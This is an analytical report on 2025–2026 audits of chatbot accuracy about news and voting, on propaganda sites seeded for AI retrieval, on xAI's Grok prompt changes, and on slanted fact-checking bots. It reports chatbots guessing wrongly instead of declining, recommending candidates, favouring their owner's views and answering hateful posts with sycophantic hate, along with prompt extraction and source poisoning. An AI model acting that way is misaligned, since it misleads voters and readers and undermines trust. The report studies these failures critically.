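An organisation can check an AI adviser's past forecasts, but someone who asks a public chatbot about the news or how to vote has no such record. Outside groups have tried to provide one by asking chatbots large sets of questions and marking the answers. The failure rates they published in 2025 and 2026 range from 0% to 90%, largely because the groups asked different kinds of questions and defined failure differently.

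### Questions about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC, is one of the broadest studies of how chatbots answer questions about news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current affairs in 14 languages, and their journalists assessed the answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20% of answers, and sourcing problems affected 31%. An answer could have every fact right and still have a significant problem if its links were missing or misleading. The broadcasters compete with chatbots for an audience, which may have led them to mark strictly.

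In an earlier BBC study, 45 journalists marked chatbots' answers to 100 questions in December 2024 and found significant problems in 51% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. The EBU and BBC report improvements since then, but warn that results from many broadcasters aren't directly comparable with the BBC's alone.

By February 2026 chatbots were scoring much higher, either because they had improved or because the test was easier. Each day for two weeks, researchers at Stanford University wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC News stories in six regional services and put them to six chatbots. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right and Grok 4 got 95.0%. When the researchers asked for free-form answers instead, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage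 points.

The chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3% correct, compared with about 90% for each of the other services. They read Hindi well, but their searches often returned English pages. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one model answered 10%, based on an English-language industry website, but the BBC Hindi article said 7%. Across all languages, more than 70% of wrong answers occurred because the model found no relevant page or relied on a different one. When it found the right page, it almost always answered correctly. Publishers also affect which pages the models use. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, probably because the BBC restricts copying by AI companies and some of them comply.

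The trial in which Full Fact recorded 39 major errors used much harder material. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They put it to GPT-5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models just before publishing their article, so the chatbots could not use Full Fact's own work on the claim. Of the 33 errors the chatbots made before the articles were published, 27 concerned pictures or video. Full Fact did not publish the number of correct answers, so the trial shows which mistakes happen but gives no error rate.

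One video in Full Fact's tests showed a fire in Glasgow, but Grok called it an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said it matched footage of a fire on a particular street in Tel Aviv that an Israeli outlet had posted on 26 October 2024. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the files themselves. But if ChatGPT couldn't see the video, it should have said so. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that the Gemini website debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google retested them after Full Fact had published its articles, so the retest can't show how the website would have answered before then.

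Publication did not always lead to accurate answers. Grok had attributed an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped the remark but denied that Mamdani was the mayor.

Full Fact has since started a regular benchmark, and published its first results in October 2026. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a ten-week test in which leading models were asked the same 22 questions every day and staff marked the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main falsehood behind any of the sensitive political questions. But models made more ordinary mistakes, giving old figures as current ones and describing a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. Repeating the questions daily also exposed contradictions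 that a single test would miss.

### Questions about voting

Voting rules are a good test for chatbots because questions about them have official answers, and a mistake can cause someone to lose their vote. The rules also change often and differ between US states. Several groups tested chatbots on these rules before the midterm elections of November 2026.

The most detailed test came from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation and extremism. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models 15 ordinary questions and five leading ones about each of ten states, in English and Spanish. They compared the replies to the ordinary questions with full answers they had compiled from official sources. In English, 71% of the replies were accurate and complete, 16% left out something a voter might need,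 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong. GPT-5.5 did best (89% accurate and complete), followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash (84%), and the other four scored between 61% and 66%.

Many errors came from rules that had recently changed. Every model except Gemini gave the deadline for Arizona voters to fix a signature problem on a postal ballot as five business days after the election. For 2026 the limit was five calendar days. With the election on a Tuesday, a voter who relied on that answer could have been two days late.

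Only 55% of the Spanish replies were accurate and complete. Most of the extra failures were omissions, such as a missing deadline, although the Spanish replies were no shorter.

Later results were no more reassuring. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, tested seven AI services with the wording of popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings when NPR, the US public radio network, reported them alongside its own test, according to Bot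 Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

In a harder test for the Washington Post, reported in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) gave six chatbots an address in every US county and asked for all the races and candidates on the ballot there. The chatbots failed to identify the congressional district in 48% of cases. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The errors often came from websites whose pages seemed to have been written with AI.

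By contrast, *AI and Elections* (2026), by States United, a US group that works on election administration, reports that factual errors in ChatGPT's answers and Google's AI summaries fell to zero between two rounds of tests. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained an error, but in January and February 2026 none did. Yet when the researchers asked who was running for governor, 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists left out at least one candidate.

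Chatbots may also influence a vote without getting a fact wrong. Four of the five chatbots NPR tested produced lists of people to vote for, McQue reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (OECD, 2026) reports that four chatbots recommended candidates to the campaign group Ekō before Brazil's 2026 elections, in breach of the country's electoral law.

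### Why the failure rates differ so much

The definition of failure makes the largest visible difference. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, announced in May 2026 that four chatbots had failed on 90% of election questions. But it counted an answer as a failure if it fell short on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that about 36% of the answers contained a factual error, and that Forum AI used its own AI model as the marker. Other studies also produced one figure for plain mistakes and a much higher one for everything they considered inadequate:

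| Study | Narrow measure | Broad measure |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | 20% had major accuracy problems | 45% had any significant problem |
| States United, January–February 2026 | 0% had a factual error | 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete |
| The Star on Forum AI, May 2026 | 36% had a factual error | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026, English | 12% were outdated or wrong | 29% were outdated, wrong or incomplete |
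| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, October 2026 | 5.9% could mislead a voter | 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate |

Even the narrow figures range from 0% to 36%, partly because the studies asked different questions. States United and de la Fuente and colleagues both covered Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania in the first half of 2026. States United asked routine questions, such as how to register and when the primary was. De la Fuente and colleagues picked states partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute, and asked about those rules. For instance, a court had ruled in 2025 that Pennsylvania couldn't reject a postal ballot just because the voter had misdated the envelope. All six models got this wrong in at least one language. The risk of a wrong answer is probably closer to States United's figure for a voter with an ordinary question, and higher for a voter whose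 state has just changed its law.

Leading questions sometimes cause far more errors than neutral ones. Stanford researchers made one detail false in some of their news questions, for example by attributing something to the wrong person. Four leading models had scored 88% to 96% on the original questions. On the altered ones, Stanford HAI reports, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time.

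The leading questions about elections misled the models much less. In English, the models refuted 91% of the false or misleading claims that de la Fuente and colleagues put to them, and affirmed about 1%. Most of these were familiar claims about voting machines or non-citizen voters, which journalists had been debunking for years, whereas Stanford's researchers had just made up their false details, so nobody had debunked them. The models also struggled with less clear-cut election claims. Five of the six failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. So a false premise seems most likely to mislead a model when it is new, minor or local.

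NewsGuard (2025) tests chatbots on false claims that are already spreading online. Ten chatbots repeated them in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. In the next published round, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots did so more than 28% of the time. These figures overstate the risk for a typical user, because one of the three prompts NewsGuard writes for each claim imitates someone trying to get round the chatbot's safeguards. The test contains no true claims, so a chatbot that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

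Rankings also change with the task. Euronews (2025) reported that Claude had the lowest failure rate in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, at 10%, compared with 46% for Perplexity. But Claude was among the worst on voting rules in 2026. The versions of Claude differed, and rejecting a well-known falsehood takes different skills from finding this year's deadline. Some audits also used developer interfaces, while others used the consumer product, which can have different instructions and safeguards. A single ranking of chatbots by truthfulness would therefore be misleading.

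### Guessing instead of declining

Chatbots could avoid many errors by admitting that they don't know, but the share of prompts they declined to answer in NewsGuard's audits fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) connects this change with the addition of web search. The share of all prompts for which they repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, partly because they answered more prompts. Among the prompts they answered, the share rose from 26% to 35%. The share of all prompts that received a correct rebuttal also rose, from 51% to 65%.

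The research firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing directly. It asks models factual questions and, among those they don't answer correctly, calculates how often they gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, from November 2026, reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from late October, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

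The firm calls this a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of questions and guesses wrongly on a share *g* of the rest, the share of its answers that are wrong is

(1 − *k*)*g* / (*k* + (1 − *k*)*g*).

A user needs to know both *g* and the share of answers a model knows. If a model knows 60% of the answers, 28% of the answers it gives are wrong when *g* is 59%, and fewer than 3% are wrong when *g* is 4%. If a model knows only 20% of the answers and *g* is also 4%, it leaves 77% of questions unanswered, and 14% of the answers it gives are wrong.

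Declining to answer has drawbacks too. In Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner's data, 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. When a chatbot doesn't know the answer, it is often best for it to refer the user to another source. When States United asked where the nearest polling station was, which a chatbot can't know without an address, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website 88.2% of the time. It did so in only 33.6% of answers to other questions, although the official site would have been just as useful.

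### How outsiders plant pages

Pages that outsiders plant for chatbots can reach a model in two ways. Retrieval may pick them up as soon as a search engine has indexed them, though the operator can stop this by blocking the site. They may also end up in the next model's training data. That takes longer, but deleting the pages afterwards won't remove what the model has learned. In both cases, publishing the same claim on many sites helps the people planting it, because repetition can look like independent confirmation.

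The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but its sites have few human readers, which is one reason researchers suspect it writes for search engines and AI models. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their 450 answers and linked to the network's articles in 56. In 2024, NewsGuard had found that chatbots repeated claims from 167 fake local news sites in about a third of their answers. A former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow created those sites.

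Other researchers doubt that flooding the web is the main cause. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to websites linked to the Kremlin, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed. They attribute such references to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Their study was small, but their questions were closer to what an ordinary user might ask than NewsGuard's, some of which imitate malicious users.

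The two explanations are compatible. If 150 websites carry the same false story, they make up 7% of the pages on the subject when there are 2,000 independent reports, but 97% when there are only five. A good search engine can rank the copies lower, but it can't show a reliable page if none exists. NewsGuard's own editor accepts that such gaps matter, and *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes how propaganda from Russia, China and Iran exploits them. Neither type of audit can show how the chatbots would have answered if the Pravda network had never existed, so the network's separate effect remains unknown.

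Blocking untrustworthy sites helps only if trusted sites don't repeat the falsehood. The rumour about Chinese cargo planes flying to Iran misled Grok and Perplexity in June 2025. The British newspaper The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had both carried the story, although the airline denied it. NewsGuard had given News.com.au a perfect score for reliability, so a filter that used those scores would have let the story through.

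A government that controls its country's press can also influence chatbots without fake websites. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods in 24% of answers in English and 33% in Mandarin. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models also gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese. The study found the same pattern for other countries with little press freedom.

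### State falsehoods in chatbots and search engines

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is one of the few of these audits to compare chatbots with what people would otherwise use. In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard took 15 recent falsehoods spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies and wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one worded as if the story were true ("why did this happen?"). They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines, and also collected the AI summaries that three of the engines display above their results.

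An answer counted as a debunking if it corrected the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and one that did only some was "muddled". The chatbots debunked about three quarters of the falsehoods. For instance, when the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise. Russia had shelled the monastery in June, and its supporters blamed Ukraine.

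For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. This test was generous to search engines, since one good link was enough to pass, even if nobody would have clicked on it. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines. AI summaries debunked most of the falsehoods but failed more often than the ordinary links beneath them. Google's summaries usually debunked the falsehood and Bing's usually didn't, although Bing displayed one for fewer than half of the questions. The summaries' higher failure rate matters because people see them without choosing to consult an AI.

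Some answers were classed as muddled because the warning came too late. Meta AI repeated a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, and attributed it to a French magazine that had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped before then would have come away with the false story.

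Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. The sites may have caused the failures, or the obscure stories may have had few other sources. Morgan Wack, who also studied Grok's replies on X, told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes where there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones, and that fact-checks in the training data can greatly improve their answers. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, because the second answer is usually better.

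Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, and that some of the "failed" answers contained useful context. The first objection is fair, because few people ask about any particular piece of propaganda. But for the same reason, Google could give its users a bad summary of such a subject for some time before anyone noticed.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

Domestic groups can use the same technique. In September 2026, two NewsGuard analysts described in Politico Magazine how chatbots treat "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers. They asked seven chatbots 24 questions each about subjects that six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites had covered during the midterm campaign. According to the results quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), the chatbots cited a pink slime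 site in 48.2% of their 168 answers, and only one answer identified the source as partisan. ChatGPT cited such sites most often (70.8%) and Grok least often (29.2%).

The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones. The analysts suggest this may have more to do with how often the sites publish than with any bias in the models. If so, a party could make its version of events more prominent in chatbots' answers by publishing more.

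De la Fuente and colleagues, however, saw no tendency to cite partisan sources. They asked about voting rules, which many government websites cover, whereas the NewsGuard analysts picked subjects that pink slime sites had definitely covered. The units also differ, since the 48.2% is a share of answers, not citations. In Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner's study, partisan outlets supplied 8.3% of the citations when the questions repeated attacks on candidates. The average answer in that study had about ten citations, so if each had an independent 8.3% chance of being partisan, 58% of answers would contain at least one partisan citation. The 48.2% is therefore plausible for questions on which partisan sites are active, but far too high as an estimate for political questions in general.

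In 7.7% of the answers, pink slime sites were the only sources cited in the text, so a reader who followed the links to check the answer would have found the same partisan account. Citing these sites doesn't prove that an answer was false, or even slanted.

### Giving the model better evidence

If poor sources cause most of a model's errors, good sources should prevent them. DeVerna and colleagues tested this in a preprint from late 2025, which Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarises. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that the US fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. Each model had to predict which of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", each claim had received.

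The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each label, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's uses of the label that were right) and recall (the share of claims with that label that the model found). Macro F1 is the average over the six labels, so a model can't score well by using only the most common ones. Random guessing among six equally common labels would score about 0.17. Without outside sources, the models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Extra reasoning added 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately but did little for Google's, which rarely found useful pages. When the researchers supplied relevant summaries from a curated collection of PolitiFact articles, the best setup's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

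The low scores exaggerate the models' weakness, because a model that called a claim "False" when PolitiFact had chosen "Pants on Fire" got the same score for that claim as one that called it "True". The high score overstates their ability, because the summaries described PolitiFact's own fact-checks and the model was often reading an article about the claim whose rating it had to predict. The experiment shows that models can find and apply an existing verdict, but not that they could check a claim nobody has investigated, as Full Fact's questions required.

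Still, the result agrees with Stanford HAI's finding that chatbots nearly always answered correctly once they had the right page, and with Pavlíček and colleagues' finding that a model was less accurate when it had to search a large collection itself. A collection of published checks could prevent many errors about claims that people repeat for years, as they do in politics. But somebody would have to keep it up to date and deal with conflicting evidence, and whoever chose its contents could slant the answers of every chatbot that used it. Even without a curated collection, the search-enabled models cited sources that were almost all credible but leaned left. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the search systems or the supply of news caused this.

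Having good sources available doesn't ensure that a chatbot uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partners supplying trusted election information in 2026, but Schaul and Duncan still found the imaginary Senate race in Missouri. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test, replies without citations were complete only a third of the time. Those replies probably came from models that hadn't searched at all.

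## Grok, its owner and the effect of a slanted fact-checker

The company that runs a chatbot can change its instructions, sources or training, while outsiders have to fill the web with pages to influence it. Grok is the best-documented case of a company making such changes. Elon Musk, who controls its developer xAI, promotes it as "maximally truth-seeking" but has also publicly promised to change answers he dislikes. Users and journalists found several changes in 2025, and xAI explained most of them.

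### Sources that Grok had to ignore

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation, and its displayed reasoning included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat credits the user Wyatt Walls with posting the screenshots, and The Decoder (2025) reports that the line appeared among Grok's search instructions. Somebody had used the system prompt to exclude sources because of their conclusions, however reliable they were. If eight out of ten good articles support the claim that Musk spreads misinformation and the model ignores those eight, the remaining two make it look as if everyone agrees that he doesn't.

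xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*). He said that Musk was not involved, that xAI removed the line once users pointed it out, and that the system was working as it should because users could see the prompts. Users did catch the change, but they did so by getting Grok to repeat its instructions, which an operator can try to prevent. The filter did not always work. Walls briefly got Grok to criticise both men, and when Fortune asked, Grok answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation".

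### South Africa in replies about baseball

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok account that replies to people on X. Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) describes a user who asked Grok to check a pitcher's pay and got an answer about attacks on white farmers, with no mention of baseball. Musk, who was born in South Africa, has called a land policy there racist against white people. The country's government says there is no evidence of persecution, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025).

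Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, while xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. The company then said that an unauthorised change, which violated its policies, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review.

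Users noticed this change because Grok applied it to everything. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, the replies would have looked like ordinary answers, and the change might have lasted much longer.

### Musk's corrections and the prompts of July 2025

xAI said employees made the February and May changes without permission. Musk announced other changes himself. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the US "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 21 June he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. The replies that Czopek lists include claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of deaths. It isn't known which replies, if any, xAI used.

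Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt that it should assume subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and should not avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok soon afterwards told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

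To test how much the prompts mattered, New York Times reporters put 41 political questions from a university survey to Grok through the developer interface, each time with a system prompt that xAI had used on a different date, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. Deaths and incidents are different measures, so a model can reverse the impression it gave in June without openly contradicting itself.

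By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mostly about government or the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues, according to the article quoted by FlowingData (2025). That is at least 21 questions to the right and about 14 to the left, so the prompts had a strong but imprecise effect. A version of Grok without xAI's instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those from ChatGPT and Gemini, which suggests that most of the slant came from the prompts rather than from training.

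Musk also intervened over individual answers. New England Public Media (2025) describes a user who asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation and got the answer "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would fix that by morning, and Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", one of his main concerns. Neither answer can be fact-checked, but a user who asked after the change would have received Musk's opinion as Grok's.

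The episode that drew the most attention came on 8 July, when Grok posted antisemitic comments on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that a code change on the evening of 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. After experiments that included removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour stopped, xAI blamed lines that encouraged Grok to offend "people who are politically correct", to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to be engaging. Grok therefore answered hateful posts with more hate, which is an extreme case of sycophancy. xAI deleted the old code and published a new prompt.

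Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, noticed that the line about offending people had never appeared in the prompts xAI published. Anyone who looked for the cause in those prompts would have suspected the wrong instructions, as Willison did at first. He also quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to the prompt couldn't push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, Grok's training had left it unusually easy to steer.

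### Searching for Musk's opinion

Grok 4 came out on 9 July, and within two days users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors. The Decoder reports similar searches on abortion and immigration.

Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on the first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict, and it searched X for Musk's posts and replied "Israel". Another user saw it search for its own earlier statements instead and reply "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok searched more widely and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

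The system prompt didn't mention Musk and included an instruction to find sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used his opinion as a guide for its answers. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It suppressed the behaviour by adding an instruction to the system prompt that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The behaviour apparently came from training and acted through retrieval, so a model can favour its owner's opinions without being instructed to.

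xAI made a second correction that day because Grok, asked for its surname, had been finding the MechaHitler story online. Willison (2025) reproduces the new instruction, which says that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences and that it should avoid searching for them. This stops Grok from picking up a silly name, but it may also stop a user who asks whether xAI has slanted Grok from hearing what journalists have found.

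Some favouritism seems to have remained. Gizmodo later reported that Grok accepted the theory that population decline caused the fall of the Roman Empire when a user attributed it to Musk, but rejected it when the user attributed it to Bill Gates. This is a simple version of the flip test that Forethought proposed. The user asked only one pair of questions, and Grok's answers vary from run to run, so the test would need many repetitions to show a pattern.

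### Voting advice in 2026

In October 2026, researchers at Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 US races. They used the developer interfaces with web search switched on, asked about each race three times, and told the models to name one candidate without hedging. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives the counts:

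| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 375 | 313 |
| Named a Republican or Democrat | 1,038 | 1,111 |
| Of these, Republican | 952 (92%) | 29 (3%) |
| Of these, Democrat | 86 (8%) | 1,082 (97%) |

The headline figures of 92% and 97% leave out refusals and other candidates. Of all answers, Grok named a Republican in 66% and GPT named a Democrat in 75%. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts and GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones, so the models weren't simply backing the likely winner.

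Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that, with web search switched off in 30 races, GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, while Grok refused to choose in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is already in the model, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and which sources it finds. Grok searched more often for candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, energy and crime, and GPT for those on health and abortion. Grok's results included a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%.

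Grok's recommendations fit the politics of Musk, who has given more than $445 million in support of Republican candidates, but the study doesn't show that anyone at xAI intended this. GPT leaned even more strongly the other way, and there is no sign that OpenAI wanted that either. However, Parikh's team found that a request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens that they could neither see nor remove. These may be hidden instructions, or just a description of the search tool. In 2025 the Times could compare Grok with a version that had no added instructions, which is harder to do if outsiders can't remove what xAI adds.

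The consumer apps refused to answer the same question, but Parikh got them to answer with simple prompts. OpenAI objected that the test doesn't reflect normal use of ChatGPT, which is a reasonable objection. A forced choice between candidates also has no correct answer, so the study measures political slant, not how often the models state falsehoods.

### Steering by choice of sources

An operator who controls a model's sources may not need to tell it what to conclude. Truth Social, the social network of Donald Trump's media company, launched an AI search engine in August 2025 that runs on Perplexity's technology. When Axios tried it, the answers relied mainly on conservative outlets such as Fox News, while Perplexity's own site used a wider range of sources for the same questions. Perplexity lets business customers restrict which sites its search uses.

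xAI has gone further and created a source of its own. Grokipedia, launched in October 2025, is an online encyclopedia written by Grok. Gizmodo sees Musk's political views in it as well as in the chatbot. If Grok cites Grokipedia, a reader who follows the link is only checking one xAI product against another. Other companies' chatbots may also find its articles, so one owner's slant could spread to systems that the owner doesn't control.

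### What a slanted bot does to its users

He and colleagues tested how people respond to left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checkers, both running on GPT-5.1. The left-leaning one could search outlets such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, and the right-leaning one could search outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. But the researchers told both bots to include fact-checking sites such as Snopes whenever possible.

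The researchers recruited 705 Americans for two experiments. Each person rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a bot and rated it again. Half the headlines were true, and the true and false headlines were each split evenly between those favouring one party and those favouring the other. In the first experiment, 412 people used each of two bots for four headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one bot and used it for all eight.

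The left-leaning bot gave the correct verdict on 88% to 91% of headlines, depending on the experiment and whether the headlines were true or false. The right-leaning bot managed 80% to 86% on true headlines and 85% to 91% on false ones. On average, trust changed like this:

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, bot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, bot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
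| True, bot said unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, bot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, bot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, bot said unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

People followed the bots' verdicts, right or wrong. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when a bot correctly called it true. Calling a false headline true had a smaller effect, so an operator may find it easier to discredit a true story than to make people believe a false one. These comparisons are rough, because the bots made few mistakes and probably made them on unusually confusing headlines.

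A bot's politics made little difference. When a bot correctly called a headline false, people's trust in the headline fell by about as much whether or not they thought the bot shared their views. In the first experiment, however, trust in a true headline rose less when both the headline and the bot were politically distant from the reader, as when a left-leaning bot tells a conservative that a story helpful to Democrats is true. Readers could have noticed the slant, because the researchers had shown them examples of each bot's sources and the citations carried red or blue badges. In Renault and colleagues' survey, by contrast, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks labelled as Grok's. Perhaps a well-known bot with a famous owner provokes more partisan feeling than an unfamiliar one.

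These results suggest how a captured checker could be useful to its readers and its owner at once. Suppose it wrongly calls a share *w* of true headlines false and gets the rest right. Using the figures from the first experiment, the average change in trust in true headlines is

0.93(1 − *w*) − 0.96*w* = 0.93 − 1.89*w*.

If the checker lies only about the 5% of true stories that embarrass its owner, trust in true headlines still rises by 0.84 on average, almost as much as with an honest checker. But trust in the embarrassing stories falls by 0.96. Users would have good reason to think the checker helps them, and its reliability on other subjects would make the lies more believable.

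He and colleagues didn't test that kind of capture. Their bots had a political slant but no instructions to deceive anyone, and the fact-checking sites helped keep them accurate. A bot restricted to partisan sources would probably do worse. The experiments also measured trust immediately after the conversation, so they can't show how long the effect lasts.

### An earlier and less hopeful experiment

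DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) found in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* that AI fact-checks didn't help people overall. They showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans, and asked some whether they believed each headline and others whether they would share it. Some people saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks written by people, and others saw or could choose to open fact-checks written by ChatGPT 3.5.

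The main measure was discernment, the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false ones they believed. If someone believes 60% of the true headlines and 30% of the false ones, their discernment is 30 points. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. Seeing ChatGPT's checks lowered it by 4.5 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

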